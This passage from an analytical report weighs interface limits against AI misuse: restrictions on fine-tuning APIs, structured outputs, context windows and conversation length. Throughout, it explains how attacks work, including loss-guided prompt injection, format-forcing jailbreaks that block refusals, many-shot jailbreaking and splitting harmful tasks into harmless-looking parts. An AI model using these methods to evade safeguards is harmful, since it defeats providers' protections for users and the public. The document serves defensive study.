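Fine-tuning can also help an attacker who doesn't want the altered model, because the API reports the loss so that developers can tell whether training is working. The loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in the desired reply, and OpenAI and Google have withdrawn log probabilities from their models' replies. For example, if the desired reply is a single token and the loss is 2.3, the model gave that token a probability of 10%.

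In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the losses reported by Google's fine-tuning API to create prompt injections that worked 65% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82% on Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 28% and 43% without the losses. Each attack cost less than $10 and required only ordinary access to the API. The prompt injections endanger other people's products because they work on the standard model that everyone uses.

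Google responded in April 2025 by setting a higher minimum learning rate and a minimum batch size of four. It told the researchers that these limits were meant to stop attackers from linking the reported losses to individual inputs, which makes them a deliberate safety measure. OpenAI began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before Labunets and colleagues had prepared a report for the company, and they did not know why.

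These restrictions also hinder honest developers. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 4.2, and the last one probably has the wrong label. If the API reports only the average, 1.2, neither an attacker nor a developer who wants to correct the label can tell which example produced the high loss. A higher minimum learning rate can also make training harder for developers, since small steps often make it more stable and the best setting depends on the amount of data.

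A provider could go further and report only one average loss for each pass through the data. Developers could still decide when to stop training. For example, if the average loss falls from 1.2 to 0.7 to 0.4 on the training examples but goes from 1.2 to 0.9 to 1.1 on examples kept out of training, the third pass has made the model worse on new material. But developers would find it even harder to identify individual bad examples. Labunets and colleagues doubt that limiting settings will work in general, because every such limit makes the service less useful.

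### Choosing among the limits

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Training on openly harmful examples | Data that looks harmless item by item | Some rejected data sets |
| Testing the finished model | Use of models with detectable damage, deliberate or accidental | Behavior that the tests don't bring out | Delays and false alarms |
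| Hiding settings and losses | Attacks on the ordinary model that rely on the loss | Harmful training | Less control, and errors that are harder to find |
| Approved customers only | Attacks from new or anonymous accounts | Accidental damage, and approved customers who are dishonest or hacked | Exclusion of those who can't get approval |
| No fine-tuning | Every attack that needs it | Attacks that use only prompts | Loss of the whole feature |

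Hiding settings and ending fine-tuning are interface restrictions. Screening and testing depend on content, and approval is a form of identity check.

Requiring approval is more useful for fine-tuning than for ordinary requests, because far fewer customers need fine-tuning and a provider can review each of them. In May 2026, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available to approved customers, under what it calls "gated" general availability. This method trains the model by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly. Microsoft also lets ordinary users in a customer's organisation train a model, but only owners can deploy it. That may stop a careless or malicious employee, but it does not stop a malicious customer.

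A provider that wants to keep offering fine-tuning would probably do best to approve customers, audit each fine-tuned model and monitor the model's internal activity while it is being used. Approval makes it harder for someone whose model fails an audit to try again from a new account, and audits catch some of the accidental damage that an honest customer wouldn't notice. Ending fine-tuning adds protection against attackers who could get past all three safeguards, but nobody has measured how many could.

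### OpenAI's closure and what remains

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its deprecations page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to create training jobs. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027.

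Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore be able to use it for about a week, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI announced the shutdown date in October, five months after it announced the end of fine-tuning.

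Judged by the reasons given in the email that Sawers quotes, which are better models, cheaper prompting and falling demand, the closure isn't a safety measure. Customers have suggested other motives. One developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI was short of computing capacity, and another in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that it wanted to save money.

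The way OpenAI closed the service also fits a commercial decision better than a safety one. OpenAI let only recent users continue, and gave them eight months. The closure affects only older models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini as open to fine-tuning, and nothing newer. The GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, which an attacker could use to do more harm, were never on that list.

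The closure may still have made misuse harder. An attacker can no longer open a new account and start training, and after January nobody will be able to create an altered model on OpenAI's platform. But people who want to fine-tune a closed model can go elsewhere:

| Service | Models | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Training for existing customers until at least the end of September 2026, use until 31 March 2027 |
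| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini | Training until the original model retires, use for a year after that |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement fine-tuning, with gated access |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available since 20 November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Available in November 2025, and Claude fine-tuning still on offer in May 2026 |

The dates for the older models on Foundry come from a Microsoft blog post by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Microsoft (2026) expanded fine-tuning in April 2026 by making o4-mini training available in more than 13 regions at lower prices. The Gemini entry comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

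Providers have differed most over whether customers can fine-tune their best models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), in November 2025 Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model, while OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 and Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the previous year. Google later didn't offer fine-tuning for its Gemini 3 models. One customer, who posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, had a product running on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down in June 2026, and couldn't move it to a Gemini 3 model.

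### What replaces fine-tuning

According to OpenAI's guide, fine-tuning lets customers do more than prompting does: they can supply more examples than fit in the context window, send shorter prompts, keep sensitive examples out of each request, and train a small, cheap model to do one task well. Restricting fine-tuning takes away these benefits, along with a way for safety researchers to run experiments.

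The simplest replacement for fine-tuning is a prompt with examples. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to write in a particular style and adds 50 sample replies of 200 tokens each to every prompt. This adds 10,000 tokens per request, or a billion a month for 100,000 requests. At $1 per million input tokens, that costs $1,000 a month, less any discount for repeated text. But the shop needs no training run and can change the style by editing the examples.

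Retrieval can replace another use of fine-tuning, which is teaching the model facts. The shop's software finds the documents that bear on a question, such as the current returns policy, and adds them to the prompt. This usually works better than fine-tuning, because a model doesn't learn facts reliably from a modest number of examples and the shop may need to update them. Retrieval helps less with style. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters says that prompting and retrieval aren't enough to give the characters a consistent personality.

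OpenAI is probably right that most customers can manage without fine-tuning. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI products, as saying that a few specialised companies are training models more than ever while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. But the passages of OpenAI's email that Sawers quotes contain no measurements, and what suits most customers may not suit one with an unusual task. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) adds that the big laboratories increasingly train models to work with their own software. Without fine-tuning, developers who use other software have fewer ways to adapt the models to it.

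Open-weight models are the closest substitute because customers can still change the weights, either on their own machines or through a managed service such as the one described in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. They may have to accept a less capable model or do more of the work themselves. Switching to an open-weight model can also reduce safety. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 has to send the training data to OpenAI, which can screen it and cut off access to the fine-tuned model, but nobody has to check what a customer does to an open-weight model on a private machine.

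## Do structured outputs make a model harder to misuse?

Most developers use structured outputs, such as forms with named fields, so that their software can parse the replies. Structured outputs can also limit what users get out of a model without changing its weights. How well this works depends on how much free text the format allows and who defines the format.

### How software enforces a format

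A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, but models don't always use it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated formats did so 93% of the time. When OpenAI added constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, the figure rose to 100%.

Suppose the online shop wants its assistant to sort complaints. Each reply must contain one field, "action", with the value "refund", "replace" or "staff".

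1. The shop sends the format with its request, written as a JSON schema, a standard way to describe fields and their permitted values.
2. The provider's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply.
3. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
4. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
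5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the reply and goes back to step 3 until the reply is complete.

The permitted tokens change as the reply grows. An opening bracket is valid at the start, for example, but not in the middle of a field's name. If p_i is the model's original probability for a permitted token, its new probability is

p′_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j

where the sum covers only the permitted tokens. Say that when the model reaches the value of "action", it gives "sorry" a probability of 67%, "refund" 24% and "replace" 9%. The grammar rules out "sorry", so "refund" rises to about 73% and "replace" to about 27%.

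The software applies these rules outside the model, so they hold even if a customer jailbreaks the shop's assistant. But OpenAI warns that a model's output can contain mistakes even when its format is valid.

Enforcement also has technical drawbacks. The first request with a new schema typically takes up to 10 seconds longer, and sometimes a minute longer. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted by Willison, says failures become rarer but more catastrophic, because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

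### How much a reply can carry

If a format permits N different replies, one reply carries at most log2 N bits of information. A choice between two values carries at most 1 bit. A free reply of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries up to

500 × log2(100,000) ≈ 8,300 bits

Most of those replies would be gibberish, but the comparison shows how much a format can limit a model's output. A choice among the shop's three actions carries about 1.6 bits, and a choice among its 300 help articles carries about 8.2 bits.

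The capacities of separate fields add up. A form with eight complaint types (3 bits), four levels of urgency (2 bits) and a yes or no on whether a refund is due (1 bit) has a capacity of 6 bits, or 64 possible replies. If the shop adds a comment field of up to 50 tokens, the capacity rises to about 836 bits, and a jailbroken model can write anything that fits in those 50 tokens. A structured output therefore isn't necessarily narrow, and many real formats include at least one free-text field.

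Developers can't always close the gap within the format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for the feature on Claude, lists maximum text length among the constraints that schemas don't support, and schemas can't limit the number of items in a list either. Even if every item must be one of the 300 help articles, a list of 100 items would carry about 820 bits. The shop would have to enforce such limits in its own software or with a cap on output tokens.

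The capacity limits how much harmful text one reply can contain, but not how much harm that reply can do. A one-bit reply can be enough to approve a fraudulent refund or send a patient home from an emergency department. A few bits may also be enough for someone who has a short list of candidate answers to a dangerous question and only needs to know which is right.

Short replies also add up. At one reply a second, a user could collect 8,300 one-bit replies in about two hours and 20 minutes, but a limit of 20 replies a day would stretch this to more than a year. Narrow formats therefore work best with rate limits and a fixed set of questions. In the attack on GPT-4o's fine-tuning service described earlier, each answer carried at most 2 bits, but the researchers could choose what to ask.

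### When the attacker writes the format

All of this assumes that the shop writes the format and its customers can't change it. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic who uses the API directly writes their own format, which can influence what the model does, just as a prompt or a prefilled opening can.

Structured outputs pose a danger similar to that of prefilling. If the format doesn't allow a refusal, constrained decoding prevents the model from refusing, however likely it otherwise was to do so. The model may still write something harmless, but its safety training mostly taught it to decline in words.

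In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models through interfaces that let customers specify the output format. With ordinary API access, their strongest attack succeeded in an average of 94.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 99.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, across five sets of forbidden requests. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful and specific, so the figures don't show whether the instructions in those answers would have worked.

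An output format can make a model easier to misuse even if it contains nothing suspicious. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that ordinary formats raised the success rate of requests for malicious code by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models, and by more than 40 points for models behind commercial APIs, including GPT-5. The attack needed only an interface that lets customers supply their own grammar.

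These results don't count against the shop's three-word form, because the shop's customers can't alter it. They do mean that a developer shouldn't let users supply any part of a format, and that a provider can't treat structured outputs as a safety measure in its own API, where the attacker may be the customer.

### Keeping a way to refuse

OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. According to its announcement, a model can still decline an unsafe request, and the API then returns the refusal in a separate field instead of a reply in the requested format. Anthropic similarly gives refusals precedence over the schema. The grammar also doesn't apply to Claude's reasoning before the answer, so the model can consider the request before the format restricts its output.

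An exit helps only if the model uses it. Zhang, Li and colleagues successfully attacked several models, including the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released with this feature. They left out Claude because, they wrote, Anthropic's API had no comparable feature. Anthropic has since added one, but we can't tell from their results whether it resists attack better.

Providers can also inspect the format. On one set of requests, a filter that checked customers' formats cut the success rate of the simpler of two attacks on GPT-4o from 100% to 3.4%, but cut the stronger attack's rate only from 99.8% to 98.1%. A guard that checked the request and the format together cut the stronger attack's rate to 75.8%. That guard ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a more capable one might catch more. The guard also checked only the model's input. Filtering the finished reply should be easier, because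 the reply contains the harmful text.

Zhang, Lu and Li propose changing the training instead. For each malicious request, they trained the model to rank a refusal in words above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. If the format rules out the refusal, the model can still write code unrelated to the request. The harmless examples have to vary, because whoever writes the format could exclude a single standard one. After this training, the attack succeeded less often than plain requests had against the original model, and the model did only slightly worse on ordinary programming tasks.

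Developers of open-weight models can't run filters on other people's computers, but they can use this defence. Users can still remove it by training the model further. For a hosted model, it makes sense to use both this defence and filters. A provider could instead stop accepting customers' own formats and offer a few standard ones, but that would take the feature away from nearly everyone who needs it.

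Anthropic limits the complexity of formats. A request can include at most 20 tools with enforced schemas, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type, and schemas can't be recursive. Anthropic says the numerical limits exist because complex schemas take too long to convert into grammars. The limits may hinder some attackers, but they aren't deliberate safety measures.

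### Do formats make answers worse?

If narrow formats made models much less accurate, developers would have a good reason to avoid them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three kinds of formatted reply. In the strictest, JSON mode, the API guaranteed valid JSON. In the next, the prompt described the format. In the loosest, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format. They tested five small or inexpensive models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, using nine versions of each prompt to account for the effects of wording.

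Requiring a structured format generally hurts reasoning. Tam and colleagues report that on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89% either way. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, but software couldn't read 60% of its JSON replies on this task, so much of the drop may come from broken formatting, which enforcing the format would have prevented.

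One cause of the losses was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, so it had to answer without working anything out first.

Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's structured outputs, which enforce particular fields as well as valid JSON:

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
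|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining last letters | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema did better than JSON mode on all three tasks. Compared with free text, it scored about 3 points lower on one task, 1 lower on another and 3 higher on the third. Each difference from free text is smaller than the standard deviation of the free-text scores, so the table gives little reason to think an enforced schema lowers scores.

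Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the original findings on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling for Llama 3 8B, where Kurt attributed most of the loss to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of another model to extract the answers. Castillo still concluded that structured outputs can reduce performance. The dispute is therefore about how often a format reduces performance and how much of that loss a better prompt would avoid.

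JSON mode matched free text on most classification tasks and sometimes beat it, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that a restricted set of answers leaves less room for error. This helps safety because the narrowest formats are the ones that suit classification. The shop loses little accuracy by limiting its assistant to three actions. A tutor that explains algebra needs long free-text fields, so a format would do little to protect it.

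These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, most of which had no separate reasoning stage. The order of the fields should matter much less for current models that reason before the format applies, as Claude does. I expect such models to lose little performance on reasoning tasks, but the 2024 results can't confirm this.

Developers using models without reasoning can put an explanation field before the answer. On Claude they should make both fields required. Anthropic's API returns required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation would follow a required answer and recreate the problem that Tam and colleagues found. OpenAI's 2024 announcement recommended a field for the model's reasoning steps, but on Claude such a field may now trigger the filter against extracting reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

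### Forced tool calls

Developers can no longer force Claude Opus 5.5 to call a tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos also reject requests that force a tool call, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still accept them.

Opus 5.5 still supports enforced formats, both for ordinary replies and for the arguments of a tool call. With an enforced format alone, the model can answer in text or decline, but the arguments of any tool call it makes will fit the schema. Forcing a tool call removes that choice. Anthropic's API does this by prefilling the start of the reply, which also makes the model skip its reasoning.

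Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the change. A safety reason is plausible, since a forced call starts the reply without a refusal or any reasoning. A technical reason is also plausible, because Opus 5.5 always has reasoning on and forced calls bypass it. But the technical reason can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* shows that the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepted forced calls, even though it also had reasoning permanently on and rejected customers' prefilling.

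Developers can no longer guarantee that the model will use a particular tool. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to search the help centre before it answers any question about returns. The shop used to be able to force the search. Anthropic now suggests telling the model in a system message that the search is required for that turn, but the model may not comply. The shop's software can check whether the search happened and send another request if it didn't.

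Replacing a forced tool call with an optional one can even widen an interface. Some developers forced the call only to get a reply with fixed fields. If the call becomes optional, the model may answer in free text, which a customer may see. Anthropic recommends that these developers instead enforce a format for the reply itself, which keeps the output as narrow as before.

### Character.AI's guided stories

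Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, restricted what users under 18 could enter. In October 2025 it announced that they would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), the company limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime, planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, and introduced age checks.

One replacement was Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual experiences in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. This resembles the shop's menu more than its three-word form, because it mainly restricts the user's side of the conversation. If a story offered three options at each of ten points, it would have 59,049 possible paths, but none would contain a message in the teenager's own words.

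The company said it made the change because of questions people had raised about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology". The American Bazaar reported that the decision followed a series of lawsuits alleging that the app had played a role in suicides and mental health problems among teenagers. The company's stated reason is vague, but it concerns young users' welfare, so the change counts as a deliberate safety measure.

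An interface restriction suits this kind of harm better than a content filter does, because a teenager can come to depend on a character over months of conversation without any single message breaking a rule. Removing open-ended chat addresses the dependence directly, but it also removes everything else teenagers used the chat for. In its apology to them, which appears in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, the company acknowledged that most had used the service creatively and within its rules.

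Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports praise for the ban from child safety advocates, but also questions about how the company would verify ages and about wider harms from chatbots. These reactions came before the ban took effect, so they aren't evidence that it worked. A fall in teenagers' use of Character.AI wouldn't show that either, since some could have given a false age or moved to another chatbot. A useful study would have to compare the same teenagers' wellbeing before and after they lost the chats.

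## Does limiting the length of inputs and conversations reduce misuse?

Software can enforce a length limit by counting, without a schema or any judgement about content. Providers and developers can set four different limits of this kind:

| Limit | What it could prevent | How a user might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Attacks that fill the prompt with hundreds of examples | Using a shorter attack |
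| Characters per message | Very long jailbreaks, and pasted documents with hidden instructions | Spreading the text over several messages |
| Turns per conversation | Gradual pressure, and safeguards that weaken over time | Starting a new conversation |
| Tokens per reply | A complete harmful program or manual in one reply | Asking for it in parts |

A cap on turns can't replace a cap on characters, because an attack that fills the prompt can arrive as a single message. A cap on characters isn't enough either, because a conversation can become harmful over 50 messages of ten words each.

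OpenAI recommends that developers cap the length of replies. The main argument for a cap is that it gives a content filter more chances to catch misuse. With a cap of 200 tokens, a harmful 2,000-token program takes at least ten replies, so the filter gets at least ten chances to catch it. If the filter has an independent 20% chance of catching each of ten parts, it will catch at least one of them 89% of the time. But a part usually looks more innocent than the whole. If the chance falls to 2% per part, the filter will catch at least one part only 18% of the time, which is slightly worse than a 20% chance of catching the whole program at once.

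### Many-shot jailbreaking

The online shop can teach its assistant a writing style by putting sample replies in the prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same ability to learn from examples. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now obsolete. The standard attack needed API access, because apps such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented turns. On Claude 2.0, it failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give harmful answers to a personality questionnaire. On requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

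The results followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of a harmful reply, n is the number of examples, and E is an average over requests. C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α is how fast it learns from the examples, and K is a floor. The table shows an invented case with α = 0.5 and K = 0. The percentages are typical (geometric mean) probabilities.

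| Examples in the prompt | C = 8 | C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |

If 256 examples take up 70,000 tokens, a 4,000-token window, the usual size in early 2023, holds about 15. Going back to that size would cut the probability in the C = 8 column from 61% to about 13%. Shortening the window makes the attack work less often, but the curve has no length below which the attack stops working. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the examples with another jailbreak made shorter prompts effective.

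A shorter window would make safety training more useful. Anil and colleagues found that training raised C but barely changed α, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. In the invented case, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples. That gives little protection if the window holds thousands of examples, but if it holds only 16, the attack's probability of success falls from 14% to 1.8%. They accept that training might be enough for models with bounded windows. They also found that larger models learned faster from the examples, so a cap that protects one model may be too high to protect a larger successor.

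Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but says the company would prefer a solution that preserves the benefits of long inputs for users. Anthropic had more success changing the prompt before the model reads it. In one test with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not determine how much the warnings would affect ordinary use.

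Evidence from later models is mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) also tested open-weight models of about that size, but found that more examples didn't always help the attacker. This may be because small models make poor use of long prompts. If so, the result wouldn't apply to the leading models.

Tests of those models have looked at other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports that an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 10.1% of the prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 answered, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Attempts to persuade the model in one go succeeded on 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, respectively. Neither method depends on hundreds of examples, so a shorter context window would probably do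 little to stop them.

### Bing's five-turn conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days users were posting strange replies from it. In one exchange that Prakash (2023) describes, the bot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* linked the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then capped conversations at 5 turns, each consisting of a question and a reply, and set a daily limit of 50 turns. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor guide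 to how many people the cap affected, because 5 turns is only 10 messages.

Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began to relax the caps within a week:

| Date | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* reports the first increase, Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* the second, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* the last two. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Microsoft dropped the daily limit for free users of the chatbot, now renamed Copilot. That April, Microsoft removed both limits for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365.

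Microsoft could relax the caps partly because it was fixing the underlying fault. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that the company added tags to help the model keep track of who had said what. The cap was meant to limit the damage in the meantime, a kind of temporary restriction that O'Brien and colleagues later proposed for emergencies. Microsoft's posts don't compare the number of bad replies before and after the cap, so its effect is unknown.

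Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI, lists the cap among its measures against harm and misuse, though the problem it describes is mild: replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The cap's purpose later changed. By September 2023, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin was calling it mostly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023).

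### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

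Whether a cap on turns would help depends on how the risk of an unsafe reply changes as a conversation gets longer. If 1% of replies are unsafe at every point in a conversation, someone who takes 100 turns will get one unsafe reply on average, whether they have one long conversation or 20 conversations of five turns, so a cap makes no difference. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each turn, reaching 10% at the hundredth, one conversation of 100 turns will produce about five unsafe replies on average, while 20 conversations of five turns will produce 0.3 in total.

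How much earlier conversation weakens a model's safeguards depends on the model. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared attacks with and without the earlier conversation. Including the conversation raised the average success rate by 12.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1 point for Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered the rate by about half a point for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cap on conversation length would have made much more difference to GPT-4o than to the other two, which suggests that better training can remove most of the need for a cap.

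OpenAI chose to keep long conversations and improve its safeguards. It had already added break reminders, which users can ignore. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that further training, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

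A later measure gives the model short summaries of earlier signs of danger. OpenAI says the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. It also says that in ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. They support its decision not to cap conversations, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT still fails after hundreds of real messages.

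### Splitting a task into small requests

The main objection to length limits is that a harmful project can be split into several shorter requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, though none does so alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. Their requests for cover letters and answers to interview questions were ones that honest applicants also make.

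Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much such requests give away. If q is the attacker's belief in the right answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and p is the belief afterwards, the leak is

p × log2(p / q)

If a question has four possible answers, an attacker whose confidence in the right one rises from 25% to 90% has gained about 1.7 bits of information. A rise to only 40% is a gain of about 0.3 bits. The attacker can gain this information from replies that contain nothing forbidden.

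Glukhov and colleagues then prove a limit on the expected total leakage. If each reply leaks at most ε bits on average, k replies leak at most kε bits, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. If ε is 0.1 and the extra term is zero, a five-turn conversation can leak at most half a bit, but 20 such conversations can leak up to 10 bits. A cap on turns limits k only within one conversation, while the attacker benefits from the total across all of them.

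A provider could instead reduce ε by randomly withholding answers. To keep 20 replies within a total of 2 bits, it would have to limit each to 0.1 bits. If the worst possible reply leaks 2 bits, the provider could answer only one request in 20, and honest users would lose 95% of the service's value on the affected subjects. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees such a limit makes the service somewhat less useful to honest users, because the same information serves both harmless and harmful purposes.

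Brown and colleagues tested splitting on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They needed only ordinary access to the target models, plus a small open-weight model to assemble the answers.

| Target model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak tested | Correct when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
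| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |

Splitting helped most clearly against GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly. But the rise in score from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the attacker's gain, because refusals count as wrong answers and guessing among four options would score 25%. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is also much easier than carrying out a biological attack.

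Each question took at most 12 requests to the target model. Twelve requests would have fitted into three conversations under Bing's original cap and used about a quarter of its daily limit.

The same problem affects agents. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks involving systems such as databases and cloud storage, and had a model split each one into three to nine parts. Leading agents usually refused the whole tasks but were much more willing to carry out the parts. Three safety classifiers classified about 97% of the parts as harmless when given each one alone. The parts don't have to run in the same session, so limiting how long an agent can work wouldn't prevent this.

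A cap on turns could make these attacks harder to detect. Attackers would have to split a long project across several conversations, and a monitor that checks each conversation separately would cover less of the project at a time.

### What a shorter window would cost

A window of a million tokens can hold several long novels, or a program of 50,000 lines, which takes up about 500,000 tokens at ten tokens per line. With a window of 4,000 tokens, a developer would have to divide that program into 125 pieces. If a fault came from the interaction of two pieces, the developer might have to check up to 7,750 pairs to find it.

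Agents fill a context window even when no one pastes in a long document. An agent that makes 200 tool calls and receives 2,000 tokens from each collects 400,000 tokens of results. If the window is too small to hold them, the agent has to discard or summarise some, and may repeat work or forget an instruction.

A moderate reduction would prevent many of these legitimate uses but do little to reduce misuse. Cutting a million-token window by 90% would leave 100,000 tokens, which is too few for the program or the agent's afternoon of work but more than the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used on dangerous requests. A window short enough to hinder many-shot attacks substantially would cause many customers to leave.

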